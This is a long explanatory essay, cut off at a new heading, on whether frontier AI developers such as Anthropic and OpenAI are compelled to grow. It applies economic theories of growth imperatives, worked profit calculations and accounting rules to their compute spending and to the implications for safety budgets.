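# Whether frontier AI developers must grow to survive: profit, reinvestment, training runs and safety budgets

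## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have multiplied their revenue and their spending on computers within a few years. Some critics of capitalism would expect this, because they hold that a firm in a competitive market must "grow or die". By this claim, a lab that stopped expanding would fail, even if all its leaders were content with its size.

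At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus it filed before offering shares to the public (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic had also just made its first operating profit. But by early November its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895 billion, according to the amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

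Anthropic may have had to grow, because a lab that stays the same size may lose its customers to better models and go under. Or the people who run Anthropic may have wanted a larger company and had the money to build one. The spending would look much the same from outside in either case, so its scale cannot settle the matter. The profit soon vanished, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company attributes this mainly to expensive compute bought at short notice. Since the question is whether Anthropic had to buy more compute, a loss caused by buying it does not answer that question.

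### What a lab sells, and where its compute goes

Labs sell access to their models. A person might pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or a coding assistant. A business more often connects the model to its own software and pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Either way, the model runs in a data centre, and every answer costs the lab money.

Compute means the computing capacity, owned or rented, that a lab uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that five developers probably have the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta. Google and Meta mostly own their chips and have large older businesses that can support an AI division through bad years. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies such as Amazon,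 Google and Microsoft. If labs must grow to survive, the evidence should be clearest at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Frontier AI developers' spending on compute has risen very fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

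The money pays for training runs, research compute and inference. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, in which chips process large amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The lab pays for a run once, however many people later use the model. Research compute goes to the exploration around such runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, tests of new ideas, and models that are never released to the public. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Its cost rises with use, and a lab would still have to pay it after stopping all research and training.

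The final training runs behind released models appear to take less than a quarter of what AI developers spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to final runs. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The estimates cover only three companies and rest on rough assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, but the pattern holds across firms of very different sizes.

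Research and training together also cost more than serving customers, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion and that the compute for serving users cost $2.7 billion, so revenue more than covered the compute used to serve them. In the same estimate, research and training compute cost another $4.1 billion, and total costs exceeded revenue by $5.2 billion. Anthropic would have closed most of that gap if it could have cut the $4.1 billion without losing customers.

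It probably could not have dropped all of it. Models that anyone can download and run on a personal computer are close behind the best ones, and Epoch AI infers that a lab would struggle to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of capability. But a company that improves its models isn't necessarily growing. Epoch AI also points out that even if the growth of compute slowed, chips would keep improving, and companies could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

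Upkeep training is the training and research that a lab needs to keep its present revenue as rivals improve. Expansion training is any further training and research, done to win new revenue or reach new capabilities. A single experiment may serve both purposes, and much of the disagreement about labs is about where to draw the line between them.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Revenue is what a firm earns from customers for goods or services delivered in a given period. Reporters often quote a lab's annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. In a fast-growing company, this figure differs greatly from actual revenue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Williams reports that its actual revenue for that quarter was $4.7 billion, so four such quarters would total less than $19 billion.

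Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business in the same period, such as compute and salaries. If the costs are larger, the firm has an operating loss. Labs generally count research and training as costs when they incur them, even if the resulting model earns nothing until the following year. Operating profit is therefore what remains after a lab has paid for much of its growth. A lab that cut back on growth might report a higher operating profit, at least for a while.

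Net profit also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts, so it can differ greatly from operating profit. Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the difference came from notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company, even though it paid out no cash.

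Cash flow tracks money entering and leaving the firm. Over those same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more than they used, according to Tully. A firm can have positive cash flow despite an operating loss because some costs, such as pay in the form of shares, use no cash. Cash is usually the better measure of whether a firm can survive, because a firm risks failing when it cannot pay a bill, but it can report losses for years if someone keeps supplying money.

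A firm raises outside money as equity or debt. Equity is the owners' stake in the firm. An investor who buys new shares gives the firm cash and receives part-ownership, with no promise of repayment. Debt is money the firm has borrowed and must repay, normally with interest and on fixed dates. An unpaid lender can push the firm into bankruptcy. Disappointed shareholders can sell their shares or vote out the directors, but they cannot demand repayment as a lender can.

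A compute commitment is a contract to pay for future computing capacity. The part that a lab cannot cancel works much like a loan. Tully finds seven such deals in Anthropic's prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, and classes 70% of that value as non-cancellable. Anthropic owes that share whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) centres on the mismatch between this obligation and the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time.

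A firm that makes a profit can pay some of it to shareholders as a dividend or keep it. Retained earnings are the running total of past profits that the firm has kept. If its past losses are larger, the firm has an accumulated deficit instead. Retained earnings are different from cash in the bank. Anthropic, for example, has a history of losses but holds an enormous amount of cash because investors supplied it, including $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total raised at $141 billion and tells prospective shareholders to expect no dividends. Anthropic has so far relied mostly on investors' capital rather than reinvested profits, and investors can decline to provide more.

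### A shop that earns less than it could

"Profit" has two meanings, and the difference matters in arguments about growth. Accounting profit is revenue minus the costs recorded in the accounts. Economic profit also subtracts the return that the owners' capital could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. In a small business where the owner also does the work, it subtracts the value of her time too.

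Suppose a shop owner earns $50,000 a year after paying her suppliers and rent and replacing whatever wears out. With the same money and time she could earn $60,000 elsewhere, say by selling the shop, investing the proceeds and taking a job. Her accounting profit is $50,000, and her economic profit is $50,000 − $60,000, or minus $10,000. An economist might call this a loss, but she can still pay every bill, and the shop can stay open at the same size for years if she chooses to keep it, perhaps because she likes running it.

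Now suppose a supermarket opens across the road and takes so many of her customers that the shop, at its present size, costs $5,000 a year more to run than it brings in. If only a bigger shop could win them back, she must either expand or close when her savings run out. This is a growth compulsion, in which a firm that stops growing will fail, whatever its owners and managers want. Before the supermarket came, she might have wanted to expand to earn the missing $10,000. That would have been a growth drive, a wish or incentive to grow in a firm that could survive without growing.

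The shopkeeper can accept a low return because she doesn't need new money from investors. A lab that runs at a loss does, and investors will compare it with everything else they could buy, so a low return might end its funding. This objection to reasoning from shops to labs seems right for a lab that would lose money even after it stopped expanding. It is much weaker for a lab that could cover its own costs at its present size, since that lab could disappoint its investors and keep operating. The way to distinguish the two is to look at a lab's profit at constant size, which is what it would earn if it paid for upkeep training but no expansion training.

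### Why the answer matters for safety

A lab's safety budget is the money, compute and staff it devotes to preventing harm from its models, under a stated definition of what counts as such work. Safety work competes with growth for some of the same resources. While researchers are using chips to test a finished model for dangerous behaviour, they can't use those chips to train its successor. If the lab spends an extra month on checks, a rival may release a better model in that time.

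If labs must grow to survive, appeals to their managers' consciences will achieve little. A company that held back would shrink and fail, and less scrupulous rivals would take its customers. The rules would have to change for all labs at once, through law or an enforceable agreement. If growth is a choice, the lab can be held responsible for it. Its directors, employees, shareholders and the public can reasonably ask why it spent money on capacity it didn't need to survive.

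Anthropic tends to write as if it has to grow. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic allocates its compute, among other things, and adds that the company would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated on their pace. This is weak evidence that Anthropic must grow, because a company that merely wanted to grow and had to justify the expense would also write such things.

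Anthropic's directors also cannot claim that the law requires them to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could still argue that a bankrupt lab benefits nobody, but that argument depends on the claim that a lab of constant size would go bankrupt.

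The two remedies can overlap. A government might impose rules on every lab even if all of them grow by choice, on the grounds that outsiders bear much of the risk. A lab that really must grow may have created that need itself by signing contracts that only a much larger company could pay for. The distinction between choice and compulsion still affects how much anyone should expect from persuading one lab to hold back alone.

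The test starts with a definition of compulsion that evidence could refute, and a calculation of the profit a lab could pay its owners without expanding. It then covers the compute contracts and rival models that might eliminate that profit, and the people who decide to reinvest it. It ends with the question of whether financial pressure explains the size of safety budgets.

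## What would count as a compulsion to grow

Economists have long debated whether firms must grow, and their distinctions help test that claim for AI labs. Richters and Siemoneit (2017) review the main arguments in *Fear of stagnation* and use a strict definition of a growth imperative, their term for a growth compulsion. It exists when outside conditions require a firm to increase its economic efforts or face "existential consequences", meaning serious difficulty earning enough revenue to cover its costs. They call any weaker pressure a growth driver.

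Some drivers of growth are so strong that they are easy to confuse with compulsions. Market leaders tend to earn higher returns on their investments, and very large companies can influence politicians or expect a government to rescue them. Richters and Siemoneit compare such advantages to an offer one can't refuse, but they still count them as drivers, because a firm that forgoes them earns less but survives. A lab that hopes to dominate its market may be in the same position. Its directors might think it mad to stop growing, even if the lab could survive doing so.

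Driouich and Kallis (2025), in *Sustaining power through economic growth*, object to defining a need for growth by how bad the consequences of not growing are, because this sorts cases by outcome and ignores the internal workings that create the need. In their theory, a society depends on growth when it needs growth to keep a particular balance of power between social groups. The stricter, consequence-based definition still seems right for a lab, because the outcome is what is in dispute. But their theory is a useful warning that a lab might need growth to keep its founders in charge, or to keep its investors and staff on good terms, without needing it to stay in business.

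In *Defining growth dependence*, Janischewski, Bohnenberger, Kranke and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who says a system depends on growth should specify the system, the unit of measurement, the meaning of "growth" and the function that would fail without growth. They reject a looser standard, under which a system depends on growth if it merely does better with it, a standard nearly every company would meet.

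For this test, the system is a single lab, considered apart from any parent company that could cover its losses. Growth means a continuing rise in the lab's annual revenue after inflation, and the question is whether the lab could keep paying its bills without that growth. Revenue is a better measure than compute or capability because a lab can replace old chips with better ones and train a stronger model while the same customers go on paying the same amount. A lab might also have to spend more each year just to keep its revenue steady. Those rising costs aren't growth, but they can lead to a compulsion to grow if only extra revenue could pay for them.

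The claim also needs a time limit of a few years. Most companies fail eventually, so a prediction that a lab will fail at some point after it stops growing could never be proved false.

### Marx and the cheaper rival

Karl Marx's argument starts with competition over costs. Suppose a workshop makes shirts for $9 each and sells them for $10. A rival buys a machine that cuts the cost to $7 and lowers its price to $8.50. At that price the workshop would lose 50 cents on every shirt, so the owner has to buy a similar machine, perhaps with profits he had meant to spend on himself. Once all the shirtmakers have the machine, nobody has an advantage, and one of them starts looking for a better one.

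Gordon and Rosenthal (2000), in *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, credit Marx as the first to say that capitalists are subject to a growth imperative. They quote his claim that competition compels the capitalist to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". Later Marxists added further pressures. Driouich and Kallis, who draw on a school of Marxist political economy, argue that capitalists also invest to reduce their need for workers who may organise against them. Richters and Siemoneit summarise a debate between Richard Smith and the ecological economist Philip Lawn. Smith argued that the division of labour keeps raising output and sends producers looking for new markets, that larger firms have lower unit costs and more to reinvest, and that shareholders push managers to expand.

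Even some economists who agreed with Marx's conclusion thought he hadn't shown it. Joseph Schumpeter accepted that every firm must accumulate capital in the end, but he wrote that Marx "did not satisfactorily establish that compulsion". Gordon and Rosenthal similarly argue that Marx mostly explained capitalists' behaviour by the kind of people they are, and left it unclear what in their circumstances compels them. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, for example, Marx calls accumulation the "immediate purpose and compelling motive" of capitalist production, which describes a drive rather than a pressure from circumstances.

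The shirt example has the same gap. The owner must replace his equipment with something better, but whether he must also grow depends on the new machine. If it makes 1,000 shirts a week and costs no more than the old equipment did, he can buy it with the money he sets aside for wear and tear, and the workshop stays the same size. If it only pays for itself at 5,000 shirts a week, he has to sell 4,000 more each week or go under.

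Economists call all spending on equipment gross investment. Net investment is what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, and only this part adds to the firm's capital. Marx's conclusion that firms must grow requires competition to force net investment, but the existence of cheaper rivals, by itself, shows only that competition forces gross investment.

Lawn narrowed the claim further in his reply to Smith. He argued that the benefits of specialisation and scale eventually run out, and that a firm whose shareholders want more profit can improve its product or cut its costs instead of selling more. He concluded that the law of survival is "profit or die", and that profit does not require growth.

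### Paying the profit to the owners

Lawn's conclusion depends on what a firm can do with its profit. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue and $92 million in costs, including interest and depreciation, which is an allowance for equipment wearing out. The company spends that allowance on replacements and pays its $8 million profit to its owners as a dividend. It then starts the next year with the same equipment, debts and capital, and it can repeat this for as long as its customers and costs stay the same. The owners can spend the dividend or invest it elsewhere.

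Only profit that a firm retains adds to its capital. A firm can therefore seek as much profit as it can get without having to grow, unless something prevents it from paying the profit out. This is the central objection to "grow or die", and Richters and Siemoneit show that it agrees with textbook economics. In a perfectly competitive market, firms make no economic profit in the long run, but they still make enough accounting profit to compensate their owners for their money and time. Owners can live well on that indefinitely. Even the shopkeeper, who earned less than that, could stay open.

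The objection assumes that the firm makes a profit at its present size, but a firm that makes a loss has nothing to pay out. Some profitable firms must keep what they make. New equipment may cost more than the firm has set aside to replace the old, or a lender may insist on repayment. The firm may need savings for a bad year, or a rival's progress may make its product unsaleable unless it invests more. None of these conditions is true of every firm, so anyone who says a particular company must grow has to show that at least one applies to it.

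Labs usually have little or no profit to hand over today, so for them the objection depends on how much profit they would make if they stayed the same size, and on whether they could then operate without new investors.

### Gordon and Rosenthal's simulated bankruptcies

Gordon and Rosenthal argue that a firm might not be able to pay out its profit safely, because if it spends everything it earns in an average year, it has no protection against a run of bad years. To measure this danger, they simulated firms that tried to stay the same size.

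Each firm has productive capital *K* and a balance of money *M*, which is negative if the firm owes more than it holds. In each period it earns a gross profit of α*K*. The rate α is random and follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The firm spends λ*K* on replacing worn-out capital and η*K* on dividends and overheads. Ignoring interest, its money changes like this:

*M*(next period) = *M*(this period) + (α − λ − η)*K*

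Under the no-growth policy, replacement matches wear, so *K* stays constant. Spending also equals average profit (λ + η = μ), so *M* would stay constant too if every period were average. In the main simulation, a firm has $1,000 of capital, earns $250 in an average period, and spends $100 on replacement and $150 on dividends and overheads. It starts with no cash and no debt, and goes bankrupt if its net debt reaches half its capital.

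Gordon and Rosenthal ran 10,000 such firms for up to 100 periods at several levels of uncertainty (σ). With no uncertainty, none of the firms failed. With σ at 0.40, more than half were bankrupt by the tenth period. At that level, profit in a typical period differs from the average by about $400, and a firm fails once it owes $500, so it has about a one in ten chance of failing in the first period alone. With σ at 0.60, 84% were bankrupt by the fiftieth period. Gordon and Rosenthal also proved that every firm following this policy will eventually go bankrupt, for much the same reason that a gambler with limited money who keeps playing a fair game eventually loses it all.

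How much this matters for real firms depends on σ, and Gordon and Rosenthal had almost no direct data on it. They started from the American stock market, where yearly returns between 1926 and 1990 had a standard deviation of about 21%. They reasoned that returns for single firms in competitive markets must vary more, and called 0.40 a conservative figure for σ. That figure is a guess, and share prices are a doubtful guide to how much one year's profit varies because they move with hopes about the distant future.

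Richters and Siemoneit object that the simulated firms behave unrealistically, because real owners cut dividends and postpone investment when times are hard. But Gordon and Rosenthal had tried something similar in another version of the model, where dividends and investment rose and fell with recent profits, and the firms' chances of survival did not improve. The firms spent more in good years, so their average spending still equalled their average profit and they had no surplus to cover the bad years.

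When Gordon and Rosenthal let the firms earn more than they spent but kept their capital constant, survival improved considerably, at least where uncertainty was low. When they raised only investment in capital, the surviving firms grew faster but were no more likely to survive. In the published version, *Capitalism's growth imperative* (2003), they concede that a plausible growth policy may achieve growth without solving the problem of bankruptcy.

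So the firms needed savings, and expansion was a poor substitute. If they had started with cash worth twice their capital, only about 3% of them would have failed within ten periods, according to the equation for *M* with σ at 0.40. Gordon and Rosenthal treat saving as a departure from the no-growth policy because it increases the firm's wealth. The measure used here doesn't count saving as growth, since a firm can save without selling more.

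Labs' profits may well be as erratic as those of the simulated firms, but in mid-2026 Anthropic had the kind of reserve, in cash and short-term investments, that protects a firm from ordinary bad luck. Its compute commitments threaten that reserve more than bad luck does, and they are a separate reason to grow from the one Gordon and Rosenthal proposed.

### Binswanger's minimum growth rate

Gordon and Rosenthal point out that one firm's spending is another's revenue, so firms in a closed economy can't all save at once unless someone outside the business sector borrows or spends the difference. Binswanger (2009), in *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies*, models an economy in which banks create all money by lending it and firms pay their costs before they sell their goods, because production takes time. Binswanger concludes that firms as a group can make profits only if the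 economy grows faster than some minimum rate.

As a simplified example, suppose all firms together spend $100 billion this year making goods to sell next year. Customers will buy those goods with the money that firms pay out next year. If firms again pay out $100 billion, and banks keep $2 billion of the interest they receive to build up their own capital, only $98 billion returns to firms for goods that cost $100 billion. If firms pay out $105 billion instead, $103 billion returns and they make a $3 billion profit. In this example, the economy has to grow by at least 2% a year for firms as a group to avoid a loss. Below that rate, some firms close, spending falls further, and the economy shrinks instead of settling at a constant size.

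The weak point is the $2 billion. Richters and Siemoneit argue that banks have no good reason to keep adding to their capital if their lending isn't growing. If banks paid the money out to their shareholders, who then spent it, firms would break even at zero growth. This is the dividend objection applied to banks. Their separate analysis of five models, *Consistency and stability analysis of models of a monetary growth imperative* (2017), found that an economy can settle at a constant size with positive interest rates, provided people spend enough of their accumulated wealth.

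Other economists have disputed the details. Gilányi argues that Binswanger's link between firms' profits and money creation is missing, but accepts that capitalist economies have to grow. Replying to two critics in *The growth imperative revisited*, Binswanger (2015) takes their agreement on this point as a sign that the result is robust. This is fairly weak evidence, because both critics used his model or a revised version of it.

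Even if Binswanger is right, the argument doesn't apply directly to a single lab, because it concerns the total profits of all firms. One company's share of that total can rise or fall whatever the economy does. A lab could make a profit on constant revenue while the rest of the economy grew, or go bankrupt during a boom.

### When innovation forces investment

Richters and Siemoneit conclude that competition, profit-seeking and money creation do not by themselves force firms to grow. The one mechanism they accept for firms is technical innovation. Schumpeter had described how new products and methods strike at existing companies' "foundations and their very lives", while ordinary price competition only trims their profits. Richters and Siemoneit therefore argue that most firms must make net investments, and that in the long run most have to grow even to earn an accounting profit. The few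 that survive without growing are usually in niches. In the later journal version, *Growth imperatives*, Richters and Siemoneit (2019) again identify innovation as the reason that firms systematically need to invest.

Their evidence for this step is weaker than their criticism of the other theories. They cite a finding that innovative firms grow faster and are more likely to hire, but this doesn't show that firms fail if they stop growing. They also rely on research about how cheap energy and machines replace expensive labour across whole economies. That may help explain why businesses buy AI, but not why a company selling AI would have to grow. As with the shirt machine, a firm could in principle replace old technology with new and stay the same size.

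An AI lab, however, may not be able to survive by staying the same size. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, so a lab with few customers has less revenue to cover it. A lab also has to keep improving its models to retain customers, and if the cost of improving them rises every year, constant revenue will eventually fail to cover it.

For example, suppose a lab has a steady revenue of $10 billion and spends $7 billion on everything except upkeep training. If upkeep training costs $2 billion every year, the lab can pay its owners $1 billion a year indefinitely. If the cost of upkeep rises by a quarter each year, it passes $3 billion after two years, and the lab makes a loss even though its revenue hasn't fallen. A lab with twice the revenue and twice the other costs would have $6 billion for the same training and could avoid a loss for five years. Doubling in size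 once would therefore only delay the loss, and the lab would have to keep growing to avoid it permanently, which is what a growth compulsion means.

The innovation argument therefore fits AI better than the others do. In Marx's argument, competition from cheaper rivals forces a lab to update its methods, but not necessarily to expand. The risk of bad luck that Gordon and Rosenthal describe is a reason to hold a reserve, and Binswanger's threshold applies to the whole economy rather than to a single firm. But the innovation argument works only if upkeep costs outgrow what a steady revenue can cover, which is far from certain because chips keep improving.

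Richters and Siemoneit also mention markets in which the winner takes nearly everything and firms must "get big fast" to benefit from lower costs or a network of users. If AI were such a market, a lab could fail because a rival was larger. Anyone who argues this has to show that customers leave smaller labs because of their size rather than because their models are worse.

### Four tests for a lab

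The arguments and objections lead to four questions about any lab that says it must grow.

1. Does the lab lose money at constant size? One year's profit isn't enough to rule out a compulsion, because the cost of upkeep may be rising. A profit that would last for several years at constant revenue would be strong evidence against one.

2. Is growth the only remedy? A lab that loses money might raise its prices, offer cheaper models, specialise, merge with a rival or renegotiate its contracts. Growth also has to work as a remedy, which it won't if each new customer costs more to serve than they pay. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's revenue in 2025 more than covered the compute used to serve its users, so extra customers could at least have helped to pay for training.

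3. Would paying out the profit cause the lab to fail? If the lab could safely give the money to its owners, then it expands by choice. If it must keep the money as a reserve, it needs to save, which is different from needing to grow. The answer supports a compulsion only if the lab would fail unless it spent the money on expansion. For a lab that makes no profit at constant size, this question doesn't arise.

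4. Did comparable firms that stopped growing fail? This checks the calculations against what actually happened. But companies often stop growing because they are already in trouble, so a failure after growth stops may have an earlier cause. A survivor may have had a rich parent company or a protected niche that other labs lack.

Under the first two tests, a lab is compelled to grow if it would lose money at constant size and could fix this only by growing. A lab that would make a lasting profit at constant size is not compelled to grow, unless the third test shows that it must spend that profit on expansion. The fourth test can raise or lower confidence in either conclusion, but it can't settle the question alone because there are so few frontier labs.

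A firm can also create its own compulsion to grow. Lawn (2025), in *Growth is always a choice and never an imperative*, argues that when national economies seem to need growth, it is because of earlier choices that societies could have made differently. The title goes too far for a lab that has already signed a contract it can't cancel and can't pay for without growing. The tests can therefore give different results for the same lab before and after a large compute deal, so each result should be dated.

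## Calculating the profit a lab could pay out without growing

A lab's accounts show what it earned while expanding, but the test depends on the profit it would make if it stayed the same size. A hypothetical lab with round numbers shows how much the two figures can differ.

Suppose the lab has annual revenue of 100, in any unit of money. Its running costs, meaning everything except training and research, come to 55. It spends another 35 on training and research, or "training" for short. Leaving tax aside, its accounting profit is 100 − 55 − 35 = 10.

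The owners have 150 of capital in the lab and could earn 12% a year, or 18, elsewhere at similar risk. The lab's economic profit is therefore 10 − 18 = −8. As Richters and Siemoneit point out, only accounting profit can be calculated objectively, because economic profit depends on what return the owners consider adequate. If they would accept 6%, the same lab's economic profit would be 10 − 9 = +1.

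The owners can take the 10 as a dividend, which leaves their capital at 150 and lets the lab repeat the year. If they leave it in the lab instead, their capital grows by 6.7% to 160. At that rate it would double in about eleven years. Revenue need not grow too, since the lab might keep the money in the bank.

Any profitable company has this choice. But the lab may have spent part of the 35 on expansion, which was subtracted before arriving at the profit of 10. It could therefore pay its owners all of its accounting profit and still grow fast, because its costs already include much of its spending on growth. Dividends alone would understate how much the lab reinvests.

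### Taking out the cost of expansion

The remedy is to split training into upkeep and expansion and subtract only the upkeep. Profit at constant size is

*P* = *mR* − *U*

where *R* is revenue, *U* is the yearly cost of upkeep training, and *m* is the margin before training, the share of revenue left after running costs. For the invented lab, *m* is (100 − 55)/100 = 0.45, so *mR* is 45.

If upkeep costs 20, the other 15 of the training budget pays for expansion. *P* is then 45 − 20 = 25, which is the reported profit of 10 plus the 15 the lab would stop spending. But *U* could be higher, and *P* depends heavily on it.

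| Upkeep training (*U*) | Profit at constant size (*P*) | Economic profit (*P* − 18) | Position of a lab that stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | +7 | Survives and gives its owners a good return |
| 35 | 10 | −8 | Survives and gives its owners a poor return |
| 55 | −10 | −28 | Loses money |

Above 27, the owners could earn more elsewhere, and above 45, the lab can't cover its costs.

In all three cases the lab reports the same accounting profit of 10. When *U* is 55, that figure overstates what the lab could pay out, instead of understating it as before. The lab is spending 20 less on training than it needs to keep its customers, so the profit will last only until enough of them leave for better models.

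A lab in that position may not have to grow, because it may have other ways to break even. Growth would cover its upkeep once revenue reached 55/0.45, or about 122, if the margin stayed the same and winning the extra business cost nothing. Raising prices by 10% would also cover it, if no customers left. These conditions are unlikely to hold completely, so a real calculation would have to estimate the change in margin, the cost of winning business and the number of customers lost.

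The margin needs as careful an estimate as *U*. If rivals forced the lab to cut its prices by a fifth, it would have to supply 25% more usage to keep its revenue at 100. Running costs would rise to about 69 if they all rose in proportion, and with *U* at 20, *P* would fall from 25 to about 11. Cheaper chips would lower running costs and raise *P*. Running costs also include some spending on expansion, such as pay for sales staff who look for new customers, which a lab that stayed the same size could save.

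It couldn't save everything at once, however. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which largely fixes its near-term costs. If the invented lab had already ordered the capacity for its 15 of expansion training, it would still owe that money after deciding to stop. It would earn *P* only once such orders had run out, or sooner if it could cancel them or resell the capacity.

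### When upkeep gets dearer every year

A profit at constant size is reassuring only if it lasts. Suppose that *U* starts at 20 and rises by 30% a year, while revenue and running costs stay flat. After one year upkeep costs 26, after two years 33.8, and after three years 43.9, which leaves a profit of only 1.1. The time until upkeep passes 45 is

*t* = ln(45/20) / ln(1.3) ≈ 3.1 years.

The owners' return falls below 12% much sooner, after about 1.1 years. If the lab kept all its profits from the start, it would have about 56 in reserve when the losses began, enough to cover the first two years of losses but not the third.

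Cutting the cost of serving customers would also only delay the problem. Even if that cost fell to zero, upkeep would exceed the lab's entire revenue of 100 after about 6.1 years. As long as upkeep keeps rising at 30% a year, the lab will eventually need its revenue to rise just as fast.

The growth rate matters more than the starting point. The lab would start making a loss after about 8.5 years if upkeep rose by 10% a year, and after about nine months if it tripled every year. You's analysis finds that total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include expansion and the cost of serving many more customers, so they don't measure the growth of *U*, but they do show that the invented 30% is modest by the industry's standards. If better chips and methods made upkeep cheaper each year, *P* would rise even if revenue stayed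 flat, and the lab could stay the same size indefinitely.

### Why a poor return can close one lab and not another

When *U* stays at 35, the lab falls 8 short of the return its owners require. Like the shopkeeper, though, it can pay every bill, and it has 10 left over each year.

The owners may well decide to sell. A buyer who wants 12% a year from a steady profit of 10 would pay about 83 for the lab (10/0.12), so the owners would lose nearly half of their 150. The lab itself would lose no money, because the sale only changes who receives the dividend. The owners might prefer to close the lab and sell its assets if that would fetch more than 83. The lab would then end by its owners' choice, which falls outside the definition of a growth compulsion.

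Suppose instead that the lab needs outside money because it has to repay an interest-free loan of 60 at the end of the year. It can use its profit of 10 and must raise the other 50 by selling new shares. The new investors want a 12% return on their own 50, or 6 a year, regardless of the 150 that earlier owners put in. The lab can offer this by giving them 60% of the shares. The old owners end up with much less, but the lab survives despite its negative economic profit.

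If the loan were 100, the lab would have to raise 90, and investors would want 10.8 a year in return. Because the lab earns only 10, investors would refuse, and it would default on the loan even though its revenue covers its yearly costs. In general, a lab of constant size can raise about *P*/0.12 from investors who want 12%, which is about 208 when *P* is 25 and 83 when *P* is 10. It can raise nothing when *P* is negative.

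The risk that investors will abandon a lab with poor returns is therefore serious only if the lab needs more money from them than it could ever earn an adequate return on without growing. Such a lab may have to promise growth because investors would have no other reason to fund it.

Investors currently seem eager to fund frontier labs. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and argues that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. But the investors in that case are backing expansion, and their willingness to do so is poor evidence that they would fund the same lab if it announced it would stay the same size and still needed their money.

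### When training counts as a cost

The calculation has treated training as a cost of the year the lab does it. US companies normally do the same in their accounts. The accounting firm Crowe notes that US accounting rules have no standard specific to AI, so companies have to apply older standards for research and for software.

Under the research standard, a company deducts research and development costs from its profit as it incurs them, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) explains that the same applies to data the company produces solely for one research project. But the company may record assets it buys for research, which could include chips, and spread their cost over the years it uses them. Two labs doing identical research could therefore report different profits because one rents its chips and the other owns them.

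The software rules allow more discretion. When customers use a model on the company's servers without receiving a copy, the model can count as software for the company's own use, according to the advisory firm CBIZ. A company can spread some of the development costs of such software over later years, but under recently amended rules it must first judge that it will probably complete the project. IAS Plus, an accounting site run by Deloitte, reports that the board that sets the rules expects software sold as a service to show signs of failing this condition more often, because developing it can be as risky as developing software for sale. If a company sells or licenses the software, it must charge development costs immediately until it has established that the product is technically feasible. According to the consultancy Embark, many companies wait until they have a working version to conclude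 this, and by then they have charged most of the costs.

A frontier training run probably counts as a risky project, since a lab can't be sure how good a model will be until it has trained and tested it. A reader can therefore start by assuming that the lab charges the cost at once, but should check the lab's stated policy before using its figures.

These rules make a distinction that resembles the one between upkeep and expansion. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, advises companies to record the cost of keeping a model accurate and up to date as an immediate expense, unless the work adds new functions. But a lab may have to add new functions just to keep its present customers, because its rivals already offer them. An accountant would class that work as an improvement, but it belongs in *U*, so *U* can't be read directly from a lab's accounts. The accounting distinction is also hard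 to apply to AI. Clinical Leader (2026), in advice to companies that run clinical trials, notes that AI tools need so much continuing evaluation and monitoring that development and maintenance are hard to separate.

### Spreading the cost over two years

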